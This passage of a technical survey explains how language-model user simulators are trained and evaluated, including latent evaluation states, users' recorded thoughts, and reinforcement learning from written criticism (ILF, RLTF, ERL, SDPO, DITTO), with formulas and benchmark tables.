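The improvement may also be narrow. In *MIMESIS*, researchers at Meta retested HumanLM on SOUL, a set of 23 tests of human simulation that includes all six Humanual collections. HumanLM beat the model it started from on all six, by 2.5 to 10.9 points out of 100, but the two models' overall scores were 49.6 and 49.7. On RealUserSim, which compares whole simulated conversations with real ones, HumanLM scored 28.4 and the original model 44.4.

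### Simulated users that rate the assistant

HumanLM's states describe the user. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, trained simulators whose states also evaluate the assistant they are talking to. A *latent evaluation state* has five components:

- an internal thought in the first person about whether the answer met the user's expectations
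- a verdict on whether the assistant followed the instructions (yes, no or partially)
- a rating from 1 to 5
- a reaction, which can be critique, praise or neutral
- feedback, a summary of the criticism or praise in two to five words, left empty if the reaction is neutral

In one conversation, the simulated user asks for help with an interface in the Firefox browser, and the assistant replies that it has no access to interfaces. The simulator generates the thought that the assistant has misunderstood. It marks the instructions as not followed, gives a rating of 2, and summarizes its critique as "Misunderstood my setup". It sends the message "try something different". A developer who saw only that message would know the user wanted another answer, but not why.

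The simulator writes the components one after another and then the message. The probability of the whole is

$$P(\mathbf{z}_{t+1}, u_{t+1} \mid c_t) = P(u_{t+1} \mid \mathbf{z}_{t+1}, c_t)\prod_{k=1}^{5} P\big(z^{k}_{t+1} \mid c_t, z^{<k}_{t+1}\big)$$

Here *c* is the conversation up to the assistant's latest answer, *z* is the five-component state, and *u* is the user's next message. In the product, each component depends on the ones before it, so a thought about a misunderstanding makes a low rating more likely. The message depends on the conversation and the complete state.

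The training data, like UserLM's, came from WildChat. Filtering left 135,901 English conversations. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 238,636 latent evaluation states for them, one for each user message after the first. It classified 14.15% of the reactions as critique, 1.26% as praise and the rest as neutral. The researchers then used SFT to train three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 base model, with and without the states.

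They tested the simulators on 4,000 other conversations. An F1 score, here out of 100, measured whether a simulator criticised the assistant at the same points as the real user. The score is high only if the simulator reproduces most of the real criticisms and adds few of its own. The correlation compares the simulator's ratings with those Gemini had inferred for the real users. SFT without states produces no ratings.

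| Size of Gemma 3 | F1, prompted | F1, SFT | F1, SFT with states | Rating correlation, prompted | Rating correlation, SFT with states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 57.3 | 72.1 | 69.3 | 0.369 | 0.394 |
| 12 billion | 67.1 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 0.375 | 0.426 |
| 27 billion | 72.4 | 73.8 | 69.9 | 0.423 | 0.449 |

The states improved the ratings at every size but made the simulators slightly worse than plain SFT at criticising when users did. Simulators with states missed more of the real criticisms. At the largest size, the simulator with states reproduced 56% of them, compared with 61% for the one without. Naous and colleagues write that their simulators beat prompted models of the same size on both measures, but the largest simulator had a lower F1 score than the prompted model. The states also helped predict what users wrote, lowering perplexity on real messages from 3.33 to 3.13 at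 12 billion parameters.

The verbal part of the state seems to help the simulator's writing more than its evaluations. A 12-billion-parameter simulator trained to produce only the rating had an F1 score of 76.4 and a rating correlation of 0.447, both better than with the full state. But its messages resembled human writing less than those of any other version.

Gemini had inferred the ratings in this test, so the researchers also used 909 conversations that the users themselves had rated after being tutored in mathematics or writing a document with an assistant. The correlation with these ratings rose from 0.244 to 0.384 for the smallest model and from 0.295 to 0.401 for the middle one. Training thus brought the smallest model up to the level of the largest, whose correlation rose only from 0.343 to 0.383, a gain that could be due to chance.

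### Ratings as a reward for assistants

A simulator that rates every answer can replace the separate judge in training an assistant. Naous and colleagues tried this with a small assistant, Qwen2.5-1.5B, which held three-turn conversations with the smallest simulator. They trained the assistant with GRPO, rewarding it for high ratings from either the simulator or a 14-billion-parameter judge. They then measured how many requirements on a checklist the assistant met in 1,024 realistic tasks.

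| Simulated user | Source of reward | Requirements satisfied | Computation (10¹⁹ operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 28.8% | – |
| Prompted | Judge | 39.8% | 5.26 |
| Prompted | Simulator | 40.5% | 2.10 |
| SFT | Judge | 40.6% | 5.29 |
| SFT with states | Judge | 41.1% | 5.48 |
| SFT with states | Simulator | 41.4% | 2.45 |

The simulator with states needed 45% of the computation when its own ratings were the reward instead of the judge's, and the resulting assistant was at least as good. The saving comes from removing the large judge, so it also occurred with the prompted simulator. The choice of simulator made a difference of less than two percentage points, while any of the training gave a gain of about eleven points or more. The saving is therefore better established than the benefit of the states. The test didn't include real users, so it doesn't show whether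 they would prefer the resulting assistant.

### Thoughts inferred by a model

The main objection to these simulators is that they learned from thoughts that no user reported. Gemini wrote the thoughts, following instructions to reconstruct the user's state "strictly based on what the user actually typed" and the quality of the assistant's answer. It had already read the user's next message, so it could always produce a thought that seemed to explain that message. Naous and colleagues introduced the states because users often leave their dissatisfaction unspoken. But if an annoyed user politely changed the subject, the instructions required Gemini to mark the reaction as neutral, and the rating depended on Gemini's own view of the answer.

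HumanLM has a related weakness, even though it learns by writing its own states. The judge compares each state with the person's reply, so the reward favours states that fit the reply, whether or not they are true of the person. If two people write the same reply to the same post for different reasons, a given state earns the same reward for both.

Simulators of shoppers and readers can also rely on invented reasons. In *Mirroring Users*, Wei, Guo and colleagues (2025) had language models write a decision process for choices people had made on recommendation services for films, books, news and other things. Each account covered what prompted the choice, which features of the options mattered and how the user weighed them. These accounts may make a simulator's predictions more accurate even if they don't give the users' own reasons.

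In *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) collected data to test how well a model can infer these reasons. They recruited 1,058 people online to chat with one of 20 models about tasks of their own choosing. During the conversation, participants privately noted their reasons for sending messages and their reactions to the answers. The dataset contains 10,174 of these notes from 2,155 conversations.

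One participant asked a chatbot for help preparing for a trip. The message looks like an ordinary travel question, but the notes show that the participant had little experience of international travel and was anxious about the trip. The chatbot sent a standard checklist. The participant thought it was generic and overlooked the conference they were going to, but in their next message they asked for a structured breakdown without complaining.

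Jin and colleagues had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 infer what participants had noted. A judge scored each guess from 1 to 5 for similarity to the real note, where 2 means minimal overlap and 3 partial overlap. The models averaged 2.93 for reasons and 2.54 for reactions, although for reactions they could usually see the user's next message. Gemini, the model that wrote Naous and colleagues' training data, did best, with 3.02 and 2.87. Naous and colleagues' task used different instructions and a different form of answer, so these scores can't be applied directly to their 238,636 states. There is also no human score for comparison, and a person might have done little better. Still, the results give good reason to doubt that the inferred thoughts are accurate in detail.

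The notes contained about 1,000 instances of dissatisfaction, compared with about 450 in the messages from the same conversations. A simulator that learns its critiques only from the messages would miss more than half of these instances.

### Training on users' own accounts

The notes help predict what a participant will say next. When the three models predicted the next message from the conversation alone, their predictions scored 21.6 out of 100 for similarity to the real one, compared with 30.6 when they also had the participant's notes. Some of this gain may be trivial, because a private complaint about an answer can be very close to the request that follows. A simulator also has to work without such notes, because none exist for a new conversation.

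A simulator can learn from users' recorded thoughts to write its own. Researchers at Meta first trained their simulator, MIMESIS, on 9.5 billion tokens of ordinary conversation, then fine-tuned it on ThoughtTrace so that it wrote a thought before each message. The second step used only 15.8 million tokens but seems to have repaired damage done by the first. On a role-playing test called MISTAKES, Qwen3.5-9B without simulator training scored 60.7 and wrote a median of 540 words of reasoning before it answered. Training on users' messages alone cut the score to 25.7 and the reasoning to 56 words. Reinforcement learning raised the score only to 36.0, and the reasoning shrank to one word. MIMESIS, which was also trained on users' thoughts, scored 63.0 and wrote 583 words.

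This is evidence that training on messages alone can stop a model from reasoning, and that examples of thoughts can get it reasoning again. It doesn't show that the thoughts have to come from people. Testing that would require training a second version on the same conversations with thoughts written by a model.

Another use of the notes depends more clearly on their being real. The researchers had GPT-5.6 search the conversations and notes for ways users make an assistant's work harder, and sort the results into 13 behaviours. The most common (41% of instances) was judging an answer by a standard the user had never stated. Others were adding requirements after the assistant had made progress (13%) and not fully answering its questions (11%). An unstated standard may not show in a conversation, so messages alone would be a poor guide to how often people have one.

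MIMESIS then practised these behaviours as a customer in simulated calls to a support service. The reward was

$$r = \frac{2e + 1.5p + n + 0.5c}{5}$$

where *e* measures whether the assigned behaviour occurred, *p* whether it came at a suitable point, *n* whether it seemed natural, and *c* whether the customer kept to the facts of the case. The researchers halved the reward if the simulator announced the behaviour instead of showing it. At the start, 41% of the larger model's attempts did this, with phrases such as "as a frustrated customer, I will now". The fault largely disappeared within 50 training steps. On a measure of how closely simulated customers behave like real ones, this practice raised the score from 73.9 to 80.2 out of 100.

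The simulator's thoughts can also help train an assistant. After each exchange, another model reads the thought and the simulated user's next message and writes a short note on how the assistant could have answered better. Training then gives more weight to the words in the assistant's answer that become more probable when the note is added to the prompt. This raised the assistant's average score with nine unfamiliar simulated users from 29.5 to 31.1. The Meta researchers describe these thoughts as model output, not as observations of anyone's mind. MIMESIS learned from real accounts how users tend to think, but the thoughts it writes in a new conversation are still guesses.

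### What people can report about their motives

A note written during a conversation is good evidence of what the user was aware of and willing to write down. It can supply facts that no observer could infer, such as the conference, and record a complaint the user chose not to make. The notes also improve predictions, which would be unlikely if participants had made them up.

A participant's note is much weaker evidence of what caused the message. A participant might sincerely write that they asked for a shorter answer because the first was unclear, when they were mostly tired. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the notes capture only conscious reasoning, and that asking for them may change the conversation, because people who expect to explain themselves may form sharper or more extreme opinions. Participants who were asked to react to an answer may have found faults they would otherwise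 have skimmed past.

A simulator can therefore overfit to stated reasons just as it can to stated preferences. An experiment could test a stated reason by changing the circumstances. If the traveller asked for a breakdown because the checklist ignored the conference, similar users should ask for one less often when the checklist covers the conference. If they ask just as often, the stated reason was at most part of the explanation.

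### Corrections from the person being simulated

People could also read what their simulator wrote and explain what is wrong with it. The traveller might say, "I wouldn't ask for a breakdown, I'd just give up and call a friend." A limited search found no study that tried to improve people's simulators using their own verbal corrections.

In HumanLM's user study, participants had to write at least 50 words about how each simulated reply resembled or differed from their own. They said HumanLM tended to share their position and the main considerations behind it, and to leave out points they thought secondary. Wu and colleagues used these comments to interpret the ratings, not to train the model.

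Two similar-sounding projects use feedback differently. The "user feedback" in Wei and colleagues' study consists of recorded choices, with no comments on the simulator. In *TellOnce* (2026), simulated users correct coding agents, which are AI systems that write software. *TellOnce* compares the simulated users' behaviour with that of five AI researchers, at 357 points where the researcher had corrected the agent and 433 similar points where the researcher had not. The simulator was good at deciding when to step in, with an F1 score of 0.906, and it stayed silent at 94% of the points where the researcher had stayed silent. Recovering the exact preference behind a correction was harder.

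Corrections from the simulated person would have an advantage over a judge's, because only that person knows about the friend. But they would also be self-reports, and someone who dislikes being seen as timid might remove an apology they would have made. A simulator trained on that correction would become more flattering and less accurate. A study would therefore have to compare the corrected simulator's messages with ones the person sends later, as well as asking whether the person recognises themselves in the simulator.

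## Written criticism as a training signal

A correction such as "I wouldn't ask for a breakdown, I'd just give up" can permanently improve a simulator only if a training method uses it to update the model's weights. GRPO can't use the words directly because it requires a numerical score for each attempt.

### What a single score leaves out

Suppose a simulated customer writes to a shop, "I'm so sorry to trouble you, but the kettle you sent leaks, and it's the second one." An LLM judge gives the message 0.9 for content, because the complaint is the right one, and 0.3 for tone, because this customer never apologises. Another attempt is suitably blunt but complains about a toaster, so it gets 0.3 for content and 0.9 for tone. Both attempts average 0.6, so GRPO treats them as equally good. If the average in their group is 0.5, training makes every word of both more likely, including the apology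 in the first and the wrong product in the second.

Separate scores for content and tone would show which fault each message has, but written criticism can also show which words cause it and what to write instead. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu et al., 2025) points out two more problems with scores. Some comments, such as "I'm not sure, maybe try again?", don't correspond to any obvious number. And when a model trains on several kinds of task, praise is easier to get on the easy ones, which biases the training.

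Criticism also gives a model something to learn from when it fails. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, analysed a simplified case in which only successful attempts earn a reward. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, reliably estimating even one component of the needed weight change takes on the order of a hundred attempts. A complete correct answer would contain more information than a criticism but take more work to write.

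### Early uses of criticism

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, introduced *Imitation learning from Language Feedback* (ILF), which has three steps:

1. A person criticises a model's output, and a model uses the criticism to write several revised versions.
2. A model picks the revision that best follows the criticism.
3. The researchers fine-tune a model to produce that revision from the original task alone, without the criticism.

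The researchers tested ILF on summaries of Reddit posts. Paid annotators described the most important shortcoming of each summary, and a version of GPT-3 wrote five revisions. GPT-3's summaries beat human-written ones in 31.3% of comparisons after SFT on 5,000 chosen revisions, and in 28.9% after SFT on human-written summaries. The gap is small enough to be due to chance, but it is surprising that the revisions were at least as useful for training, because the human-written summaries were generally better. They suggest that revisions are easier for a model to imitate.

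Much of the improvement in the revisions came from trying again. When the model revised its summaries without any criticism, the new versions beat the originals in 59.4% of comparisons. Criticism raised this to 63.9%, and choosing the best of five revisions raised it to 69.1%. A fair test of criticism therefore has to compare revisions made with it to revisions made without it.

Two other methods from 2023 use criticism while the model is working, without changing its weights. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), a model writes an answer, criticises it and revises it, for up to four rounds. GPT-4's revised replies in conversations won 74.6% of comparisons with its first attempts. In mathematics, however, its score rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%, because models often failed to notice their own mistakes. ChatGPT, for example, found nothing wrong in 94% of cases. The gains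 exceeded five points when an outside source identified the wrong answers.

In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) had a model write a note after each failed attempt about what went wrong, then put up to three of these notes in the prompt for the next attempt. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, this method solved 91%, compared with 80% for GPT-4 without it. On questions about Wikipedia articles, written reflection improved accuracy by eight percentage points more than just showing the model its previous attempt.

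The drawback of both methods is that the model doesn't keep what it has learned. A simulated customer that has to be told it is "too polite" today will need the same reminder tomorrow, and every round of criticism and revision takes more computation. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes methods mainly by when they use language. Criticism at run time improves one episode, or a few if the model has a memory, while criticism in training affects everything the model does afterwards.

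### Criticism as a label

Luo and colleagues' *feedback-conditional policy* keeps the criticism in words throughout training. (A *policy* is the model's way of choosing what to write.) In their main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open base model, answered mathematics questions, and GPT-5-nano commented on the answers in the style of a professional reviewer. The researchers then put each comment in front of the question and trained the model to reproduce the answer that had received it. Bad answers stayed in the training data, labelled with comments such as "Incoherent and incomplete". The loss, which is the quantity that training reduces, is the ordinary one for SFT:

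$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FCP}} = -\log \pi_\theta(o \mid x, c)$$

Here *x* is the question, *c* is the comment, *o* is the answer, and π is the probability that the model with weights *θ* assigns to that answer. At test time, the user puts praise, such as "Accurate and clear", before a new question, and the model writes the kind of answer that has earned such praise.

This works because of Bayes' rule. An ideally trained model would give each answer a probability proportional to

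$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid x)\; p(c \mid x, o)$$

which is the original model's probability of writing the answer, multiplied by the probability that the critic would make this comment about it. Suppose the original model is right 10% of the time, and the critic praises 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Half of the praised answers are then right, so asking for a praised answer would raise the model's accuracy from 10% to 50%.

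In a second stage, the model answers prompts that include praise, GPT-5-nano comments on the new answers, and the model trains on the answers paired with these comments. If an answer written under the label "accurate" is wrong, it gets a new label. The average score on five mathematics tests rose from 27.0% to 28.8% after the first stage and to 38.7% after the second. GRPO, using numerical scores from GPT-5-nano, reached 38.4%. The difference is negligible, since other settings for the second stage gave averages between 32.8% and 37.7%, but the result shows that a method based on comments can match one based on scores.

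The procedure still used numbers, despite the paper's title. The researchers checked which answers were correct so that they could pick one right and one wrong answer to each question, and they used GPT-5-nano's scores to assemble the collection of praise. In the second stage, praise for conciseness could also make training unstable, because short answers received more of that praise and the answers kept getting shorter. Luo and colleagues solved this by removing comments about length.

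The trained model also follows negative labels. On one set of mathematics problems, it got 68.5% right when the prompt contained praise and 17.1% when it contained harsh criticism. Prompting for worse answers is of little use in mathematics, but a developer might want a simulated customer whose messages are muddled or rude.

### Learning from one's own revisions

A model that needs praise in its prompt still depends on someone choosing the right words. Three methods from 2026 remove the criticism from the prompt by the end of training. They all rely on a model often doing better when its prompt includes a criticism of its earlier work. For example, a simulated customer leaves out the apology when the prompt includes "too polite". The model with the criticism can therefore teach the same model without it, and no stronger model has to demonstrate the right answer. Training moves the model's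 behaviour without the criticism *h*, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, towards its behaviour with it, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x, h)$. ILF used a similar idea with a single round of fine-tuning, whereas the newer methods apply it repeatedly during reinforcement learning, as the model improves.

Song and colleagues call their approach *reinforcement learning from text feedback* (RLTF). They first tried letting the model revise its answers and using GRPO to reward both attempts. This can teach a model to use criticism without improving its first attempts, but users want a good answer the first time.

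Their remedy, *self-distillation*, trains the model to write the revision straight away. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, writes a first attempt. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, criticises it, and Llama writes a revision. Training then uses the revision as if Llama had written it without seeing the criticism. In simplified form, this part of the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SD}} = -\,(r_1 - \bar r_0)\,\log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)$$

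where $y_1$ is the revision, $r_1$ is its reward, and $\bar r_0$ is the average reward of the first attempts at the same task. A revision that beats this average becomes more likely as a first answer, and one that falls below it becomes less likely.

The choice of average can determine whether the model learns from successful revisions. Suppose one of four first attempts is correct and all four revisions are. Ordinary GRPO would compare each revision with the average revision, so every difference would be zero and the model would learn nothing when the criticism had worked best. Comparing each revision with the average first attempt, which scores 0.25, instead gives a difference of 0.75.

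The loss also leaves out a standard correction. The model wrote the revisions with the criticism in its prompt, and some of them would be very unlikely without it. An exact calculation would weight each revision by the ratio of its probabilities with and without the criticism. But that ratio is a product over all the words in the answer, so it can become extremely large or small, and training was less stable with it. Song and colleagues omit the weighting and accept a small systematic error.

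They also tested *feedback modeling*, in which Llama learns to predict the criticism of its own attempt, with the loss $-\log \pi_\theta(c \mid x, y)$ added to the usual reward. This gives the model practice in recognising mistakes but doesn't teach it how to revise. Neither method needs criticism at test time, although a model trained with feedback modeling can write its own and use it to revise.

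The table compares first attempts after training. It gives the share of correct answers for the puzzles and mathematics, and LLM judges' scores from 1 to 10 for the two writing tests.

| Test | GRPO | GRPO with revisions | Self-distillation | Feedback modeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 0.373 | 0.352 | 0.802 | 0.880 |
| Binary Matrix (puzzles) | 0.125 | 0.950 | 0.976 | 0.978 |
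| MATH500, after training on DAPO problems | 0.526 | 0.523 | 0.548 | 0.567 |
| LitBench (stories) | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench (varied writing) | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

Both methods beat GRPO on every test, by a wide margin on the logic puzzles and a small one in mathematics. Binary Matrix is an exception to the finding that rewarding revisions does little for first attempts. Self-distillation worked less well when the researchers replaced the criticism with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct, so the content of the criticism matters. But the critic was about 30 times the size of the model it criticised, so some of the improvement may come from the larger model's knowledge of how to solve the problems.

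### Reflections written by the model itself

In *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (ERL), by Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), the model reflects on its own attempts instead of relying on a larger critic. It tries a task and receives feedback from the environment, such as the result of its moves in a game. If the attempt scored poorly, the model writes a reflection on how to improve and tries again with the reflection in its prompt. GRPO trains the model on both attempts and the reflection. The reflection receives the second attempt's reward, so the model learns to write reflections that help. Reflections that led to success go into a memory for use on later tasks.

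A separate SFT step then trains the model to produce successful second attempts without the reflection:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}} = -\,\mathbb{1}(r_2 > 0)\,\log \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x)$$

The first factor is 1 if the second attempt, $y_2$, earned any reward and 0 otherwise. After training, the model needs neither reflections nor the memory.

Shi and colleagues tested ERL on two grid games whose rules the model had to discover by playing, and on HotpotQA, where it had to search for information to answer questions. The table shows the average reward, from 0 to 1, for Qwen3-4B. In the version without reflection, the model saw its first attempt and a general instruction to do better. The researchers gave GRPO ten attempts per task and ERL five first attempts and five second attempts, to keep computation similar.

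| Task | GRPO | ERL without reflection | ERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban (pushing boxes to targets) | 0.06 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| FrozenLake (crossing ice without falling in) | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| HotpotQA | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.56 |

In Sokoban, about one third of the gain over GRPO came from the written reflection, and the rest came from the second attempt and other parts of the procedure. In FrozenLake, a second attempt without reflection was worse than GRPO, so the reflection accounted for the whole gain. The other model, Olmo-3-7B, improved much less in Sokoban, from 0.04 to 0.20, and reached 0.24 without the memory. The researchers suspect that a model that is bad at analysing its failures can store wrong explanations and keep using them.

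### Criticism that reaches individual words

RLTF's self-distillation and ERL both require a second attempt to learn from. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduces *self-distillation policy optimization* (SDPO), in which the model learns from its first attempt instead. After the model has written an answer and received feedback, it recalculates the probability of each word in that answer with the feedback in its prompt. A word that has become less likely is probably part of the mistake.

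In one of their examples, the task is to write a program that returns all numbers from 1 to *n*. The model writes a range ending in "n + 1", which includes *n*, and the feedback is "Don't include n." Most of the program remains as likely as before, but "+ 1" becomes less likely. SDPO gives each token its own advantage:

$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

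Here *f* is the feedback and $y_{<t}$ is the answer up to that point. If the probability of the plus sign falls from 0.8 to 0.2, its advantage is log(0.2/0.8), or about −1.4. A token whose probability doesn't change gets an advantage of 0. In the message about the kettle, the apology could get a negative advantage while the complaint was left unchanged. GRPO can't treat the two differently with a score of 0.6.

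The calculation covers not only the token the model wrote but also the likeliest alternatives. The complete loss adds up the difference between the two sets of probabilities at each position:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SDPO}} = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\big\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big)$$

KL is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The loss directly updates only the side without feedback, because otherwise the teacher could reduce the loss by learning to ignore the feedback. The teacher also has to change slowly. When it always used the newest weights, training eventually broke down and the best accuracy was 36.1%. Accuracy reached 50.6% when the researchers kept the teacher close to its starting point. The model needs no feedback at test time.

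The main test used recent competitive programming problems, with error messages and failed test cases as feedback. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 27.9% to 48.8% with SDPO and to 41.2% with GRPO. Unlike GRPO, SDPO can also train the model on a problem when every attempt so far has failed. On nine very hard problems, training on the feedback from each failure found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for sampling repeatedly from the unchanged model.

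Some of the benefit came from correct answers rather than criticism. The teacher also saw a correct solution if another of the model's attempts at the same problem had passed the tests. After 60 training steps, accuracy was 39.9% with error messages alone, 42.6% with solutions alone and 48.3% with both.

SDPO depends on how well the model uses feedback. Its advantage over GRPO was small for the smallest Qwen3 model, and it did worse than GRPO with Qwen2.5-1.5B. Scheurer and colleagues found a similar limit in 2023. When instructed to remove particular words from a sentence, only the largest version of GPT-3 succeeded with any regularity, and its success rate was just 38.5%.

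Hübotter and colleagues also report that SDPO did better than using SFT to train the model on the teacher's successful answers, which reached 42.7%. They take this as evidence that correcting the model's own attempts works better than copying revisions. But the comparison doesn't show whether SDPO or RLTF is better, because it used SFT on answers from the initial teacher instead of RLTF's loss, which lets the model learn from bad revisions too.

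### Why human conduct is harder

Apart from ILF's summaries and RLTF's writing tests, the main evidence for training on criticism comes from mathematics, code, puzzles and questions with known answers. Sun and colleagues point out that human behaviour is different because conversations have several turns, and feedback on them is noisy, subjective and covers several qualities at once. Their method, DITTO, puts first attempts and revisions in the same GRPO group, and they compared it with variants of RLTF, ERL and SDPO on simulated social encounters.

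A judge's comment that a simulated customer is "too polite" is an opinion, whereas an error message about division by zero states a fact about the program. The real customer might have apologised, and then a model that follows the criticism becomes less like the person. RLTF checks each revision against a reward, but if the same judge provides both the criticism and the reward, a revision that follows bad advice will score well. SDPO's loss contains no such check, and Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge that misleading feedback may prevent learning. They leave open whether the method works for tasks without a checker.

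ERL's filter also depends on success being easy to define. The model learns to copy any second attempt that earns a reward above zero, which makes sense in a game where failure earns nothing. A judge who scores conversations from 0 to 1 will rarely give exactly 0, so the model would copy a reply scored 0.2 as readily as one scored 0.9.

RLTF's creative writing results show that criticism can raise scores even when there is no correct answer. But LLM judges gave those scores, and a good story isn't necessarily one that a particular person would write. Gandhi and colleagues found that a judge's scores can also rise while the replies become less human.

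Criticism can also contain information the simulator has no way of knowing. A model can learn to solve a puzzle unaided because the solution follows from the puzzle, but a person's next message doesn't follow from the persona in the same way. Suppose a judge who has read the real message writes, "This traveller would have mentioned the conference." The revision will mention a conference, and training on it will make the model more likely to mention one when nothing in the prompt suggests it, so the simulator will probably learn to invent details.

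Revising a conversation is also more complicated than revising an answer. If the customer's second message becomes blunter, the shop may reply differently, so the rest of the conversation has to be simulated again. Criticism of the whole conversation may not identify which message went wrong.

Finally, simulated people should vary as real people do, whereas a program that passes its tests can be the same every time. If one real customer in ten apologises, so should one simulated customer in ten. But if a judge criticises every apology, training will eventually remove them all.

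## How DITTO learns from criticism

During DITTO's training, the simulator attempts a task, an LLM judge criticises the attempt, and the simulator tries again with the criticism in its prompt. GRPO then compares the two attempts and updates the model. Sun and colleagues treat the criticism as *privileged information*, which a model has during training but not afterwards.

### From draft to refined rollout

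A training step starts with a prompt, *x*. It may contain a user's goal and the conversation so far, a scene from a novel and profiles of the characters, or a multiple-choice question about what a character in a story believes. In Sotopia, a collection of simulated social encounters, the prompt describes a situation and gives the simulated person a private goal, such as selling something for at least a certain price. Another model plays the other person, and the conversation lasts up to 20 turns.

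The model first writes a *draft rollout*, $y_0$, from the prompt alone. The judge reads it and returns a reward, $r_0$, and a written criticism, *h*:

$$(r_0, h) = \mathcal{J}(x, y_0)$$

In Sotopia, the judge scores seven qualities: believability, the relationship with the other person, knowledge gained, secrets kept, social rules, money, and success in reaching the goal. The reward combines the scores into one number. The criticism explains what went wrong and suggests what to do instead.

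In CoSER, a test in which models act out scenes from novels, the criticism comes from a judge that compares each simulated scene with the original dialogue, lists the flaws and rates each from 1 to 5 for severity. When GPT-4o played a scene from *Pride and Prejudice*, it scored 34.5 out of 100 for fidelity to the characters. The main flaw the judge found was that Mr Bennet was warm and supportive when he should have been sardonic and detached.

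The same model then writes a *refined rollout*, $y_1$, with the criticism added to the prompt:

$$y_1 \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, h)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model with its current weights $\theta$. The judge gives this second attempt its own reward, $r_1$. In the formula, the prompt includes the criticism but not the draft, though the criticism may quote the draft. If the task is a conversation, the simulator restarts it.

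### The joint update

The model writes *G* drafts for each prompt, and each draft gets its own criticism and refined rollout. All of them go into one group:

$$\mathcal{G}(x) = \{y_{i,0},\, y_{i,1}\}_{i=1}^{G}$$

The index *i* identifies the pair, 0 marks the draft and 1 marks the refined rollout. Each rollout's advantage comes from comparing its reward with the rewards of the whole group:

$$A_{i,j} = \frac{r_{i,j} - \mu_r}{\sigma_r}$$

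where $\mu_r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of all 2*G* rewards.

Training then compares each token's probability under the weights now being updated with its probability under $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the model as it was when it wrote the rollouts. For a token *w* that follows the text *v* in a rollout, the ratio is

$$\rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(w \mid x, v)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(w \mid x, v)}$$

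The token's contribution to the update depends on this ratio and on the rollout's advantage:

$$c(\rho, A) = \min\big(\rho A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

The *joint loss* adds up these contributions over every token *t* of every rollout, then averages over prompts. For one prompt it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{group}} = -\sum_{i,\,j,\,t} c(\rho_{i,j,t},\, A_{i,j})$$

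The clipping, with its limit *ε*, stops a single batch from changing the model too much. *OdysSim* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a larger project by the same lead researchers, sets the limits at 0.8 and 1.28. A batch therefore stops affecting a token once that token has become 28% more likely in a good rollout or 20% less likely in a bad one.

DITTO trains the model to apply the criticism without seeing it by leaving the criticism *h* out of the ratio. The model wrote the refined rollout after reading *h*, but the joint loss uses the probability of that text given the task alone. If the rollout scored well, training raises this probability. Suppose a simulated customer leaves out the apology in 10% of drafts and 90% of refined rollouts, and the judge prefers the messages without it. Training will raise the 10%, and eventually the customer will usually leave out the apology on the first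 attempt. DITTO therefore needs neither a judge nor criticism after training.

Like RLTF's self-distillation, the joint loss leaves out the correction for text that the model wrote with criticism in its prompt. For the message without an apology, that correction would multiply the refined rollout's contribution by roughly 10/90, or 0.11. Song and colleagues show that revisions corrected this way would on average move the model in the same direction as ordinary first attempts. DITTO's ratio *ρ* can't make this correction, because it compares old and new weights rather than prompts with and without criticism. The refined rollouts therefore count in full, which gives the criticism much more influence.

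DITTO also keeps one of GRPO's weaknesses, because it gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. Even if the judge identifies the apology as the only fault, that information affects the joint loss only through the model's second attempt. The apology becomes less likely because it is common in low-reward drafts and rare in high-reward refined rollouts.

The *feedback loss* compares the refined rollouts only with each other. For one prompt it is

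$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{fb}} = -\sum_{i,\,t} c(\hat\rho_{i,t},\, \hat A_i)$$

The advantage $\hat A_i$ uses the mean and standard deviation of the refined rollouts' rewards. Sun and colleagues don't write out $\hat\rho$, but the purpose of this loss is to make the model better at responding to criticism, so both of its probabilities must include *h* in the prompt. The complete loss is the sum of the two:

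$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{group}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{fb}}$$

Without the feedback loss, nothing would directly train the model to use criticism, and the refined rollouts might stop being better than the drafts. Sun and colleagues checked this in Sotopia by tracking the difference between the refined rollouts' rewards and the drafts' rewards. The difference grew during training when they used both losses, but without the feedback loss it grew at first and then shrank. Performance also levelled off without the feedback loss, so the shrinking difference more likely means that the refined rollouts had stopped providing much to learn from than that the drafts were catching up.

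### A worked example

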